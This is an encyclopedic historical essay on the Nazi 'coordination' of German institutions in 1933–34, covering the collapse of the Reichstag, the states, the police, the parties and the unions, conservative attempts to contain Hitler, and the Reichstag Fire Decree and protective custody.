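# Gleichschaltung and other rapid collapses of institutional checks

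## The checks on power in Germany in January 1933 and the order in which they fell

On 30 January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany. Hitler's party, the National Socialist German Workers' Party (the Nazi Party, or NSDAP), held only three cabinet seats, including his own, and conservatives held the rest. Parliament, the seventeen federal states, the courts, the tenured civil service, rival parties, trade unions, newspapers, churches and the army each had some means of obstructing a chancellor. Less than six months later, on 14 July 1933, the government made the Nazi Party the only legal party. By then most of these institutions had either disappeared or come under Nazi control. The Nazis called this process *Gleichschaltung*, which English-speaking historians usually translate as "coordination".

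A check is an institution that can refuse, block, expose or punish an act of the government. A police chief can refuse an order, a parliament can block a law, and a court can punish officials, while a newspaper can only expose what they do. An institution can continue to exist after it has stopped being a check. The Reichstag, the national parliament, met 19 times under Nazi rule and passed seven laws, while Hitler's cabinet enacted 986 without it. The date an institution lost its power to refuse therefore matters more than the date it was formally abolished, and the two were sometimes almost a year apart.

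### The word Gleichschaltung

The word *Gleichschaltung* joins *gleich* ("same") and *Schaltung* ("circuit" or "switching"). In electrical engineering, it meant putting all switches on one circuit so that a master switch could control them. Some accounts credit Franz Gürtner, the justice minister, with its first political use.

The word "Gleichschaltung" entered German law on 31 March 1933, in the title of a law that Axel Tschentscher translates as the *Preliminary Law for the Enforced Alignment of the States with the Empire* (1933). It had a narrow meaning there. The law dissolved every state parliament except Prussia's, which voters had just elected, and re-formed each one in proportion to that state's votes in the Reichstag election of 5 March. Communist seats stayed empty. The law did the same to district and town councils. It also let state governments legislate without their parliaments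 and depart from their own constitutions.

The term's wider meaning soon became more common than its legal one. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Gleichschaltung* applies the term to the rearrangement of political, social and cultural life to serve Nazi goals, including social clubs and children's leisure. The museum also uses *Selbstgleichschaltung*, or self-coordination, for cases in which an organisation adapted to the regime's wishes before or without a direct order.

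### The checks that existed on 30 January

The president had the strongest position. He was supreme commander of the armed forces and, according to the Bundestag's history of the period, could dissolve the Reichstag and issue emergency decrees with the force of law. He could also appoint and dismiss chancellors, so Hindenburg could have dismissed Hitler at any time until his own death in August 1934. In January 1933 Hindenburg was an 85-year-old former Prussian general who, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*, distrusted democracy and the constitution he had sworn to uphold.

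The Reichstag could reject laws, remove a chancellor by a vote of no confidence and annul an emergency decree by simple majority. Hitler's coalition had no majority in the Reichstag elected in November 1932. The upper house, the Reichsrat, represented the state governments, and constitutional amendments needed its consent as well as the Reichstag's. Its independence depended largely on that of the states, because whoever controlled enough state governments also controlled the Reichsrat.

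The states had their own governments, parliaments and police forces, and Nazis led the government in only four of the seventeen. But the Reich (the national government) had already taken control of Prussia, the largest state, from its elected government in July 1932, and a court ruled that October that the takeover was partly legal, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *The Weimar Republic*. The case showed that judges, who had tenure, could rule against the government but had no means of their own to restore a deposed ministry.

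Civil servants could delay, question or decline to carry out an unlawful order, and the constitution protected them when they did. According to the historian Hans Mommsen (1973), Articles 129 and 130 left governments little room to interfere with officials, except in a limited group of "political" posts. Weak coalitions and frequent changes of cabinet had increased the officials' influence. But most were conservative and saw themselves as guardians of the public interest against the parties, so it was uncertain whether they would use their protection to defend a parliamentary republic.

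Outside the state, the parties were the most organised opposition. The Social Democrats (SPD) had been the strongest party until 1932. The Communists (KPD), the Catholic Centre Party, its Bavarian sister party and two small liberal parties also sat in the Reichstag, but the Communists refused to work with any of the others. The trade unions could call a strike, but with more than five million people out of work in October 1932, strikers had good reason to fear for their jobs. Newspapers could publish what ministers wanted to hide. Professional bodies, universities and associations chose their own members and leaders, and could refuse to expel people or endorse the government. The universities were unlikely to resist, since most professors and students had rejected the republic well before 1933.

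The remaining checks were the churches and the army. The 28 regional Protestant churches and the Catholic Church had pulpits, schools and associations that no ministry ran. The army was the only body with enough weapons to remove a government by force. It took its orders from President Hindenburg, so its value as a check depended heavily on him.

### Government by decree since 1930

Several of these checks were already weak when Hitler took office, mainly because of how Germany had been governed for the previous three years. The use of emergency powers went back further. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 emergency decrees and six enabling acts, laws by which parliament hands legislative power to the cabinet, between 1919 and 1923 alone. Stibbe, writing on the two enabling acts of late 1923, finds that the centrist parties saw a temporary dictatorship,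 on terms set by parliament, as a way to protect democracy and preferred it to giving the military full powers. Hitler's request for an enabling act in 1933 therefore had respectable precedents.

In 1930 parliament stopped being able to take the power back. The last government with a parliamentary majority, a grand coalition from the Social Democrats to the business-friendly German People's Party, fell on 27 March 1930 over unemployment insurance. Timm (1952), in *Die deutsche Sozialpolitik und der Bruch der Großen Koalition im März 1930*, treats that day as the decisive break, because no later Reichstag produced a democratic majority that could form a government in the normal way. Hindenburg then appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Centre Party, whose authority rested on the president's powers under Article 48 of the constitution.

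The Reichstag's right to annul emergency decrees was tested in July 1930, in a sequence of events described by Weimarer Republik e.V. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected Brüning's budget bill by 256 votes to 193, and the government put a modified version into force by emergency decree. On 18 July the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221. Brüning had the president dissolve the Reichstag at once and issued the measure again, slightly altered, as a new decree. The right to annul decrees remained in the constitution, but a chancellor with the president's backing could now respond to its use by having the Reichstag dissolved.

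The election that followed in September 1930 made the Nazis the second-largest party. Fearing something worse, the Social Democrats tolerated Brüning and voted against motions to remove him. The Reichstag held 94 sittings in 1930 and 13 in 1932, when Hindenburg invoked Article 48 sixty times, by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's count. In September 1932 the deputies voted against Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, by 513 to 32, but he stayed in office through another dissolution and another election. By January 1933 the president and a handful of advisers decided who would be chancellor.

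Courts still sat, newspapers still criticised ministers and elections still removed deputies, so it would be too much to conclude that the republic was already finished. In January 1933 Hindenburg refused to let Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor, dissolve parliament and govern without it under a long state of emergency. Rossol and Ziemann (2023), in *Ausnahmerecht, Gewalt und Selbstgleichschaltung*, stress that contemporaries had no idea how long the Nazis would last. They quote two diarists, a Jewish teacher in Breslau and a Catholic innkeeper in the Eifel hills, who both expected a civil war and then a communist revolution.

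### The order of events

The table lists the main steps, counting 30 January as day 1. Phase 1 ends with the one-party law of 14 July, and phase 2 with the merger of the presidency and the chancellorship in August 1934. The SA and SS were the Nazi Party's paramilitary forces.

| Phase | Day | Date | Step | Check affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 Jan 1933 | Hindenburg appoints Hitler | Presidency |
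| 1 | 3 | 1 Feb | Hindenburg dissolves the Reichstag | Reichstag |
| 1 | 19 | 17 Feb | Göring issues shooting order | Prussian police |
| 1 | 24 | 22 Feb | 50,000 auxiliaries join the police | Prussian police |
| 1 | 30 | 28 Feb | Reichstag Fire Decree | Courts, press, states |
| 1 | 35–40 | 5–10 Mar | Reich takes over remaining states | States, Reichsrat |
| 1 | 53 | 23 Mar | Reichstag passes Enabling Act | Reichstag |
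| 1 | 61 | 31 Mar | First coordination law | State parliaments |
| 1 | 68 | 7 Apr | Civil service law | Officials, judges |
| 1 | 68 | 7 Apr | Second coordination law | State governments |
| 1 | 93 | 2 May | SA and SS seize union offices | Unions |
| 1 | 106 | 15 May | Women's federation disbands | Associations |
| 1 | 144 | 22 Jun | Interior minister bans the SPD | Parties |
| 1 | 149–157 | 27 Jun–5 Jul | Other parties disband | Parties |
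| 1 | 166 | 14 Jul | One-party law | Parties |
| 2 | 175 | 23 Jul | Pro-Nazi list wins church elections | Protestant churches |
| 2 | 236 | 22 Sep | Reich Culture Chamber law | Press, arts |
| 2 | 366 | 30 Jan 1934 | Law abolishes state parliaments | States |
| 2 | 381 | 14 Feb | Cabinet abolishes the Reichsrat | Reichsrat |
| 2 | 549 | 1 Aug | Law merges presidency and chancellorship | Presidency |

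The police of Prussia, the largest state, were the first check to fall. Hermann Göring, one of the three Nazis in the cabinet, ran the Prussian interior ministry. He told the state's police to use their guns against "enemies of the state", by which he meant the left, and then added members of the SA, SS and other right-wing paramilitaries to their ranks. The shooting order came eleven days before the decree that suspended basic rights, and more than a month before the Reichstag gave up its powers.

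Several later checks failed partly because earlier ones had. By the time the Reichstag voted on 23 March, the Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding. The Enabling Act, published in the Reichsgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Behebung der Not von Volk und Reich* (1933), records the consent of the Reichsrat. The Reich government had secured that consent two weeks earlier by taking over the state governments. When the SA entered the union offices in May, the unions had no friendly police force or state government to turn to.

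Formal abolition came late and sometimes broke the regime's own laws. Article 2 of the Enabling Act barred the cabinet from making laws about the Reichstag and Reichsrat as institutions, but the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934, two weeks after a wholly Nazi Reichstag had authorised the cabinet to create new constitutional law. By then nobody in the states was in a position to object, because the *Second Law for the Enforced Alignment of the States with the Empire* (1933) had installed governors there, on Hitler's nomination, to ensure that state governments followed the chancellor's policy.

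### Coordination from above, violence from below and self-coordination

Rossol and Ziemann distinguish three processes that ran at the same time. Coordination from above worked through decrees, laws, appointments and bans. Local SA and SS units carried out violence from below, occupying town halls, seizing court officials and forcing mayors to resign. Self-coordination came from within organisations and from ordinary people.

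In March 1933, Wilhelm Frick, the Nazi interior minister, put pressure on state governments from Berlin while stormtroopers created disorder in the state capitals. The national government then used the disorder as its reason for sending in Reich commissioners to restore order. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The So-Called Coordination*, this pattern began in Hamburg on the evening of 5 March, when SA and SS men occupied the city hall as the interior ministry in Berlin was giving the city's government its instructions. By the end of May, some 500 senior local officials and 70 mayors had lost their posts. During 1933, the Nazis probably imprisoned more than 80,000 people, and at least 500, perhaps twice as many, were killed or died from mistreatment. Newspapers reported on the early concentration camps, partly as a deterrent.

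Self-coordination is harder to measure because it left fewer victims and fewer orders. Luise Solmitz, a Hamburg housewife and former teacher whose diary Rossol and Ziemann use, hung out the old imperial flag on 31 January and wept with friends at a Hitler speech on the radio. On 8 April she wrote that she felt extremely well under the dictatorship. She came to see it less favourably later, when her husband's Jewish descent began to matter. Among organised groups, Protestants close to the church coordinated themselves fastest and most fully, since many pastors hoped for a Christian revival of the nation. At the universities, some professors adapted because they misread what the Nazis wanted, while others, especially scientists, saw a use for their own programmes, such as "racial hygiene".

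It is not always clear whether organisations adapted freely or gave way to force. The Federation of German Women's Associations dissolved itself on 15 May, which ended it as an independent voice but also left the regime no organisation to take over. Most of the parties that disbanded in the summer did so amid arrests. The main union federation tried to move closer to the regime by distancing itself from the Social Democrats, but the SA destroyed it anyway. Joining the Nazi Party does not prove belief either. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that many people rushed to join to protect their jobs at a time of high unemployment.

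Rossol and Ziemann argue that without this cooperation the one-party state would not have come as quickly or as smoothly. This can't be tested, but it is consistent with the manpower available. Stormtroopers could occupy union buildings and town halls, but they could not have occupied every faculty, parish and choral society in the country within six months.

### Plan or improvisation

Historians disagree about how much of this the Nazi leadership planned in advance, as part of a larger dispute about Hitler's role. In *Adolf Hitler in der Sicht von Gefolgsleuten und Zeitgenossen*, Mommsen wrote that the dominant view in the early 1980s placed Hitler at the centre of decisions and made him the main source of the regime's escalation. He associated this view with Hugh Trevor-Roper and Gerhard Weinberg. Mommsen belonged to the opposing camp, the functionalists, who explain the regime's course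 more by rivalry between its parts and by reactions to events.

The argument that Hitler had a plan in 1933 is based on his demands. He immediately demanded new elections, and after the vote he told the cabinet that an enabling act was now necessary. Earlier governments had declared temporary emergencies to return to the constitution, but Hitler did not intend to return to it.

The argument that the Nazis improvised rests on the sequence of events. Rossol and Ziemann write that the Nazis followed no blueprint, and they cite Hans-Ulrich Wehler's description of the state takeovers as a strategy of disempowerment with many improvisations. The decree of 28 February was a response to a fire that a Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, set alone, according to the evidence historians now accept. Hitler had counted on a Nazi majority in the election of 5 March, but the official returns, *Die Wahlen zum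 Deutschen Reichstag von 1919 bis 1933*, show that the NSDAP won only 43.9 per cent on a turnout of 88 per cent (39.3 million of 44.7 million eligible voters) and needed its nationalist partner for a majority. The national boycott of Jewish shops on 1 April was an attempt to channel attacks that local activists had already begun. Hitler remarked that "everything is going much faster than we ever dared to hope", which suggests that he was not following a timetable.

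On this evidence Hitler had a settled aim, to rule without parliament or rivals, but no schedule for reaching it. The lack of a schedule may even have helped him. Course notes from the University of Oregon set out the argument that opponents never had a single revolutionary moment to rally around, because the appointment was legal, the cabinet looked conservative, and each later step had some appearance of legality. This explains well why the Social Democrats and the Centre hesitated, since they wanted to defend a constitution that Hitler had not yet openly broken. It is a weaker explanation for the defeat of the Communists, who were protesting in the streets on the first day and whom the police and the SA crushed by force.

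## Why conservative politicians believed they could contain Hitler

The conservatives who made Hitler chancellor expected to control him because they held most of the seats in his cabinet and had the president's confidence. Franz von Papen, a Catholic nobleman who had been chancellor for six months in 1932, negotiated the arrangement. President Hindenburg had to approve it, and he relied on Papen, on his son Oskar and on Otto Meissner, who ran the president's office. Alfred Hugenberg, a press owner, led the German National People's Party (DNVP), whose 51 deputies brought a parliamentary majority within reach.

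### The bargain of January 1933

Hindenburg had several times refused to make Hitler chancellor. On 13 August 1932 he offered Hitler the vice-chancellorship under Papen. Hitler demanded the chancellorship and a government without coalition partners, and Hindenburg refused. In the November election the Nazis lost two million votes. A review essay in The New York Review of Books, on books by the historians Timothy Ryback, Peter Fritzsche and Benjamin Carter Hett, argues that this decline did more than the party's earlier rise to bring conservatives and Nazis together. Conservatives had few voters of their own, and if the Nazi Party collapsed they would have no mass support against the left.

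On 4 January 1933 Papen met Hitler in Cologne, at the house of the banker Kurt von Schröder. In Schröder's postwar account, published by German History in Documents and Images, Papen proposed a government of conservatives and Nazis that he and Hitler would lead together. In Ryback's version, Papen at first wanted to be chancellor himself, with Hitler as his deputy until Hindenburg had lost his fears. In a state election in Lippe in mid-January, the Nazis won back about half of their November losses. Afterwards Hitler still insisted on the chancellorship, but for the first time he considered leaving many important ministries to conservatives.

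*Otto Meissner, State Secretary in the Office of the Reich President* (Meissner, 1945), a sworn statement to American investigators, reports that Hindenburg wanted Papen back as chancellor and hesitated over appointing Hitler until the end of the month. Papen won him over by arguing that ministers from the other right-wing parties would restrict Hitler's freedom of action. He also warned that the Nazis might revolt if the chance passed. Oskar von Hindenburg opposed the Nazis until he spent about an hour alone with Hitler at the house of Joachim von Ribbentrop, a Nazi businessman. In the taxi home he said only that there was no help for it and the Nazis had to come into the government. Meissner took part in these events and had reason to stress Papen's role, but the argument he reports fits the cabinet Papen put together.

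Hugenberg objected mainly to the new elections that Hitler demanded. Rumours that Schleicher was about to stage a military putsch hurried the talks along. On 30 January, according to Weimarer Republik e.V., Hitler overcame Hugenberg's last doubts by promising that the elections would not change the cabinet's make-up. Hitler gave up little by promising this, since he expected to win a majority that would free him from his partners. Ritthaler (1960), in *Eine Etappe auf Hitlers Weg zur ungeteilten Macht*, calls the decision to hold elections Hugenberg's first defeat.

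### The safeguards and how they failed

Foreign journalists saw the same safeguards as Papen did. *GERMANY*, a report in the American magazine Time, listed four: Papen himself, the foreign minister Konstantin von Neurath, the defence minister Werner von Blomberg and the finance minister Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk. Besides Hitler, the only Nazis in the cabinet were Frick and Göring, and Göring headed no national ministry.

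The conservative majority in cabinet was weaker than it looked because most of its members had no party behind them. They were trusted acquaintances of the president or specialists in their field, and a specialist who resigned could be replaced without a political crisis. Hitler had solemnly promised never to part with his colleagues, and Ritthaler suggests that they may have felt obliged in return not to desert him. Hugenberg, by contrast, had joined as the leader of an independent party and could cite the coalition's terms and threaten to leave.

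Hitler was meant to deal with Hindenburg through Papen, who had the right to be present whenever Hitler reported to the president. That arrangement lapsed at the end of April. By then it mattered less, because Hindenburg had overcome his dislike of Hitler surprisingly quickly. He hoped the new government would end Germany's political disorder, rather than serve as a stopgap in which the Nazis would wear themselves out, and he was ready to excuse its early excesses.

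Blomberg was supposed to keep the army out of Hitler's hands, but he turned out to favour Hitler. Hugenberg tried to place a DNVP deputy, Otto Schmidt-Hannover, beside Blomberg as a watchdog, but soon failed. Ritthaler heard in the spring of 1933 that three DNVP deputies had asked Blomberg for help and that he had harshly refused to intervene in politics. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with the separate bargain the army was making with Hitler. The conservatives also lost the Stahlhelm, a veterans' organisation with close ties to Hindenburg. Its leader, the labour minister Franz Seldte, broke with his conservative allies in March and April and removed Hitler's opponents from its leadership.

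The Enabling Act gave the conservatives a new safeguard because it let the cabinet make laws, and the Nazis did not begin with a majority there. The act was also due to lapse if another government replaced "the present" one. In April the DNVP's leaders reminded members that the act's validity depended on the coalition. If Hugenberg left the cabinet, someone could argue that a different government now held office and that its laws had no basis. But it was mainly up to President Hindenburg to decide whether the government had changed, so this safeguard too depended on his willingness to act against Hitler.

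### Göring and the Prussian police

Papen's post as Reich commissioner for Prussia looked like the most solid safeguard, since nearly three fifths of Germans lived there. According to a dispatch from the *Daily Express* correspondent in Berlin, reprinted in the Hawera Star's *New Cabinet of Germany* (1933), Hitler at first refused to let Papen have the post because it carried control of two thirds of the German police. In the final settlement, Papen became commissioner and Göring became acting Prussian interior minister under him.

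This division of offices mattered more than the number of cabinet seats. A majority in the national cabinet could block a bill or a budget, but it had no part in the daily orders a Prussian interior minister gave his police, which determined whose meetings could go ahead and who was arrested. Papen was Göring's superior and could have tried to overrule him, but he did not stop the shooting order or the enrolment of the auxiliaries. Göring could therefore cripple the other parties during an election campaign while the conservatives still outnumbered the Nazis in the cabinet.

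Some people saw the danger in advance. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report Goering and Frick Will Be Included in New Von Papen Cabinet*, published when Papen still seemed likely to return as chancellor, described the interior ministry as a key position and reported considerable anxiety among Jews that Göring would get it. After listing the safeguards, *Time* also noted that Frick would run the national electoral machinery and that Göring would have similar control in Prussia.

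Papen gave up the commissioner's post on 7 April, the day a new law gave Hitler the powers of a governor in Prussia. By 10 April Göring was Prussian minister-president. He had controlled the police since the first week of Hitler's government, while Papen was still commissioner.

### Hugenberg's resignation

Hugenberg tried to make himself indispensable through economic policy. He ran the Reich ministries of economics and of food and agriculture, along with their two Prussian counterparts. He planned to relieve farmers of debt and raise their purchasing power, so that the public would credit him with the recovery and no one could remove him. Ritthaler points out that this plan was flawed because Nazi propaganda could ignore Hugenberg's small successes and credit the large ones to Hitler.

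Hugenberg never got the powers he had bargained for. In his resignation letter, which Ritthaler prints, he complained that labour law and social policy were supposed to pass from Seldte's ministry to his own after the March elections, but never did. In Prussia he remained a commissioner rather than a full minister, so he could not merge the departments. Nazi newspapers attacked him as a reactionary employer, and officials delayed his measures. In late April or early May Hitler asked him to merge the DNVP with the Nazi Party, and he politely refused.

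The World Economic Conference, which opened in London on 12 June, gave Hitler a better opportunity. Hugenberg submitted a memorandum arguing that colonies and land for settlement would be the best way to restore Germany's ability to pay its debts. The British and French press took this as proof of imperial ambitions, and the German delegation disowned the memorandum as a private opinion. It is disputed whether Neurath had approved it beforehand. Krosigk writes in his memoirs that Neurath refused so diplomatically that Hugenberg mistook the refusal for consent.

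On 21 June the authorities dissolved the DNVP's youth and self-defence organisations across the country, on the pretext that Communists and Social Democrats had infiltrated them. Hugenberg wrote to Hindenburg that he and his friends had no defence against these bans, although he belonged to the government. None of the four ministries he held commanded any police.

Hugenberg had meanwhile sent a former party chairman, Oskar Hergt, to East Prussia to find out whether the president would support him. Hergt talked to Oskar von Hindenburg for two hours and found him surprisingly positive about the Nazis' record in government. On 23 June Hugenberg asked the cabinet to recall an official from the London delegation and complained about his own treatment. The other ministers, conservatives included, sided with Hitler. Hugenberg decided to resign, and on 27 June he took a copy of his letter to the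 chancellery.

According to Hugenberg's own account, which is the main evidence for that meeting, Hitler asked him to stay on condition that he gave up some of his offices, accepted a Nazi state secretary and dissolved his party. When he refused, Hitler paced the room and warned that thousands of officials who belonged to the DNVP would lose their posts, and that the fight would be over in three days. The threats were hardly necessary, because that same morning a DNVP deputy had agreed the main terms of the party's dissolution with Frick, without Hugenberg's knowledge. The party executive approved the dissolution by 56 votes to 4. That evening Hitler sent word that his request for Hugenberg to stay had been a misunderstanding.

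Ritthaler doubts that a firmer stand would have prevented one-party rule, given how power was distributed by then. He thinks that if Hitler had needed force to break up a conservative party, more people might have recognised his aims earlier. Hugenberg resigned quietly and promised not to go into opposition, and so gave up his last threat, a public dispute over whether the Enabling Act was still valid.

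### Papen and the Marburg speech

Papen stayed on as vice-chancellor for another year. In a study summarised by Brown-Fleming (2011) in *Article Note*, the historian Larry Eugene Jones argues that Papen and other Catholic conservatives wanted a power base inside the Nazi state from which to promote a hierarchical society under God's moral law. Jones holds Papen more responsible than anyone else for Hitler's appointment.

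On 17 June 1934 Papen used what remained of that position to criticise the regime in a speech at the University of Marburg. In the speech, written by the conservative author Edgar Jung, he attacked press censorship, the use of terror and the talk among Nazi radicals of a second revolution. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, stopped newspapers from printing it. Papen offered to resign, but Hitler persuaded him to wait.

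AP (1934) reported on 30 June that the conservatives around Papen said they wanted to reform the government, not seize it. In the killings that began that day, the SS shot Jung and Papen's press chief, Herbert von Bose, and Papen spent several days under house arrest. He still did not break with Hitler. The official minutes in the Bundesarchiv's *Ministerbesprechung vom 1. August 1934, 21.30 Uhr* (1934) list him as present when the cabinet took up the law that gave Hitler the president's powers. Later that month he went to Vienna as Hitler's envoy.

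The speech came too late to have much effect. In early 1933 Papen could claim the president's attention, had formal authority over the Prussian police, and had allies who led a party and a veterans' organisation. By June 1934 he had only a small staff, and the president was dying.

### How well Papen's remarks are documented

Two remarks appear in almost every account of the containment plan. In one, Papen promises that within two months the conservatives will have pushed Hitler so far into a corner that he'll squeak. In the other, he tells a critic who fears he has put himself in Hitler's hands that "we've hired him". Neither comes from Papen's own records. Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a conservative landowner who opposed the deal, reported the first in notes that a journal published in 1959. The second comes from Krosigk's 1951 memoirs. The New York Review of Books attributes the first remark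 to Papen and Hugenberg together, which shows how loosely it has been repeated.

The exact words are therefore uncertain, but the belief behind them is much better documented. Meissner described Papen using the same argument on Hindenburg, and the distribution of cabinet posts makes little sense without it. Opponents of the Nazis believed it too. *Worth pondering unfortunately*, an essay reposted as Norman Finkelstein's, quotes the diary of Harry Graf Kessler, a diplomat and patron of the arts. On 31 January, Kessler recorded a friend's view that Hitler was the prisoner of Hugenberg and Papen.

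### Misjudgment or shared aims

Many historians explain the failure as a misjudgment of Hitler. Henry Ashby Turner, in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996), emphasizes the errors and rivalries of a few men and argues that they could have avoided his appointment. Ryback's *Takeover* supports Turner on the timing, showing that Hitler's plans kept failing until the last days of January. Arnold Brecht, a senior Prussian official before 1933, rejected the charge that Hindenburg, Papen and Schleicher had meant to hand Hitler power. The introduction to his *Arnold Brecht über Paul von Hindenburg, Franz von Papen und Kurt von Schleicher* (1967) blames the conceit of an elite that looked down on Hitler as an upstart corporal. Rossol and Ziemann also write that the conservatives overrated their own influence and underrated the Nazi movement.

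This can't be the whole explanation, because Hitler had not hidden what he wanted. He had demanded one-party rule from Hindenburg in person in August 1932. Hett observes in *The Death of Democracy* that Hitler lied constantly but also said clearly what he planned to do. In *Hitler's First Hundred Days*, Fritzsche stresses what the conservatives and the Nazis had in common. In his view, the men around Hindenburg were determined to exclude the left, destroy the republic and set up a dictatorship, and needed the Nazis to do it.

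Hugenberg's conduct supports Fritzsche. He resisted Hitler over new elections, the terms of the Enabling Act, his own ministries and attacks on his own party. But his resignation letter contains no protest against the mass arrests or the ban on the Social Democrats, imposed four days earlier. He also told Hitler that going into opposition would make no sense for the DNVP, because if it succeeded, Marxists or Communists would end up governing Germany. Because he believed this, he could not credibly threaten to bring the government down.

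Papen and Hugenberg shared Hitler's aim of ending parliamentary rule, but they would have had no reason to bargain so hard over offices if that were all they wanted. They wanted a large share of power in the dictatorship, and they misjudged how long Hitler would let them keep it. The conservatives also disagreed among themselves. *The German Right in the Weimar Republic*, a review in Reviews in History of an essay collection edited by Jones, describes the right's common hostility to the republic as giving only an illusion of unity. Seldte's defection and Neurath's behaviour over London fit that description well.

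*How Democracies Die* (2018), by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, argues from this and similar cases that established politicians who ally with a popular outsider, hoping to control him, usually strengthen him, because the alliance makes him respectable and brings him closer to office. The book advises parties to isolate such figures, even if that means working with ideological opponents. It also recognises that some politicians give way because they share enough of the outsider's programme, an explanation that fits Hugenberg better than simple error.

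Isolating Hitler would not have restored democratic government in January 1933. The Nazis and the Communists had together won half the vote in November, so a cabinet that excluded both could not have commanded a reliable majority. The realistic alternative was emergency rule by Schleicher or another general. Turner accepted this but still thought a military regime would have been far less harmful than Hitler's. This limits what Levitsky and Ziblatt's advice could have achieved so late, but it does not justify the deal, since even an authoritarian government under Schleicher would not have needed to put Göring in charge of the Prussian police.

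## Emergency decrees, mass arrests and the Enabling Act

From the first week of Hitler's government, Göring could give orders to the Prussian police, but the law still limited what they could do. Detainees could appeal to a judge, and newspapers could appeal against bans. Two presidential decrees in February 1933 and an act of parliament in March, all signed by President Hindenburg, removed these limits.

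### Article 48 and the decree of 4 February

Article 48 of the constitution let the president take whatever measures he needed to restore public safety and order when these were seriously disturbed or threatened, using the army if necessary. For that purpose he could temporarily suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property. The constitution provided for a further law on how to use these powers, but parliament never passed one. *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* (Raithel and Strenge 2000) attributes this partly to Hindenburg, who did not want limits on his authority.

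German governments relied on a template for emergency decrees that the justice ministry had drafted in the summer of 1919. It had separate clauses for suspending rights, transferring executive power, raising penalties and setting up special courts. Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was president until 1925, combined these clauses as needed. By 1921 he had signed more than a dozen decrees that both suspended rights and transferred executive power, mostly in response to unrest on the far left. Most covered a district or a region, but one in September 1923 covered the whole country and lasted five months. By 1933, German officials and judges had seen many such decrees take effect and end.

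The *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten zum Schutze des Deutschen Volkes* (Reichsgesetzblatt, 1933), issued on 4 February at the start of the election campaign, let the authorities break up a meeting if speakers insulted state bodies or senior officials. They could also ban a newspaper for printing such insults, calling for a general strike, or publishing plainly false news that might endanger vital interests of the state. Because the cabinet was itself a state body, it was hard to campaign against it without giving the police a pretext.

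The decree also let the police detain people for up to three months. According to Stadtarchiv Göttingen's *Schutzhaft*, the police still had to suspect the person of a crime, and the detainee could appeal to a local judge. Both safeguards disappeared three and a half weeks later.

### The Reichstag Fire Decree

Hindenburg signed the second decree on 28 February, the day after the Reichstag fire. It has a preamble and six short sections. The preamble, as translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Reichstag Fire Decree*, cites Article 48 and describes the decree as a defence against "Communist acts of violence that endanger the state".

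Section 1 suspended all seven rights "until further notice". The police could now search homes, open letters, listen to telephone calls, confiscate property and lock people up beyond the limits of existing law. The suspension lasted until 1945, but a lawyer reading the phrase in March 1933 would not have taken it as a sign of permanence, because most of Ebert's decrees had used it too.

Section 2 let the Reich government temporarily take over the powers of a state's highest authority if the state failed to take the measures needed to restore order. Raithel and Strenge call this a double authorisation, because the Reich government both used the powers and decided whether a state had failed. Within two weeks the government had used Section 2 against Bavaria and other states. Section 3 obliged state and local authorities to obey.

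Section 4 punished anyone who disobeyed orders under the decree, or urged others to, with at least a month in prison or a fine of 150 to 15,000 marks. If the disobedience killed someone, the penalty could be death. Because the section did not limit what the orders could contain, the executive could in effect create new offences. Section 5 replaced life imprisonment with death for treason, arson and several other crimes. It also made plotting to kill a minister, armed rioting and political hostage-taking punishable by death. Section 6 brought the decree into force at once.

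The decree did not provide for review by a judge. On 7 March the district president in Hildesheim, in Prussia, corrected local police forces that had assumed that it did. In an order that Stadtarchiv Göttingen reproduces, he described detention under section 1 as purely a police matter in which the courts had no part, and ruled out bringing detainees before a judge.

In theory, the Reichstag could still have demanded the decree's repeal. The historian Konrad Repgen, in an extract that Morsey reprints, explains why it could not do so in practice. The Nazis held 288 of the 647 seats, less than half. But with the 81 Communists in custody or in hiding, only 566 deputies remained, which gave the Nazis a majority. The decree allowed the police to hold the Communists, whose votes would have been needed to repeal it.

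Officials soon stopped treating the preamble as a limit. On 3 March the Prussian interior ministry extended the decree to cover anyone who worked with Communists or supported their aims, even indirectly, and this included the Social Democrats. In later years the authorities used the decree against church groups and opponents of vaccination.

Historians disagree about how new the decree was. Karl Dietrich Bracher stressed its differences from earlier decrees and saw it as part of a revolution. Mommsen stressed its similarity to the decree that Papen's government had used against Prussia in July 1932, and concluded that Hitler had used tools that conservatives had left him. Raithel and Strenge trace the wording of section 1 further back, to the template of 1919, but argue that its purpose and use in 1933 were new. The familiar wording helped the government because an official who had carried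 out Ebert's decrees had no obvious reason to refuse this one.

### Protective custody, camps and deaths in 1933

The police called detention under the decree "protective custody". They needed no charge, only a finding that someone had acted against the state. The campaign against the Communists had already begun, and the Nazis had occupied the party's Berlin headquarters on 23 February, but the decree allowed far more arrests.

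Rossol and Ziemann give regional figures. The authorities locked up 1,500 Communists in Berlin between late February and April, 3,000 in Bavaria, 1,400 in the district of Halle and 900 in Baden. In the Rhineland and the Ruhr, the police and the SA arrested 8,000 Communist officials. In Leipzig 476 people went into protective custody. These counts add up to more than 15,000 but omit much of the country. The total for the year was probably above 80,000. The death toll was somewhere between 500 and 1,000. It is so uncertain probably because many victims were in places that no state authority supervised.

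The SA held prisoners in cellars, pubs, barracks and backyards, often for only a short time. In early March Rudolf Diels, who ran Berlin's political police, admitted that his men could not get into the places where stormtroopers were torturing their opponents. The first official concentration camps, including Dachau, opened that month to relieve overcrowded prisons. The SS, the SA or a state government ran each camp. In Göttingen the police cells had room for just over 20 people. When they were full, the police used the court prison, and when that was full, they could send prisoners to the camps.

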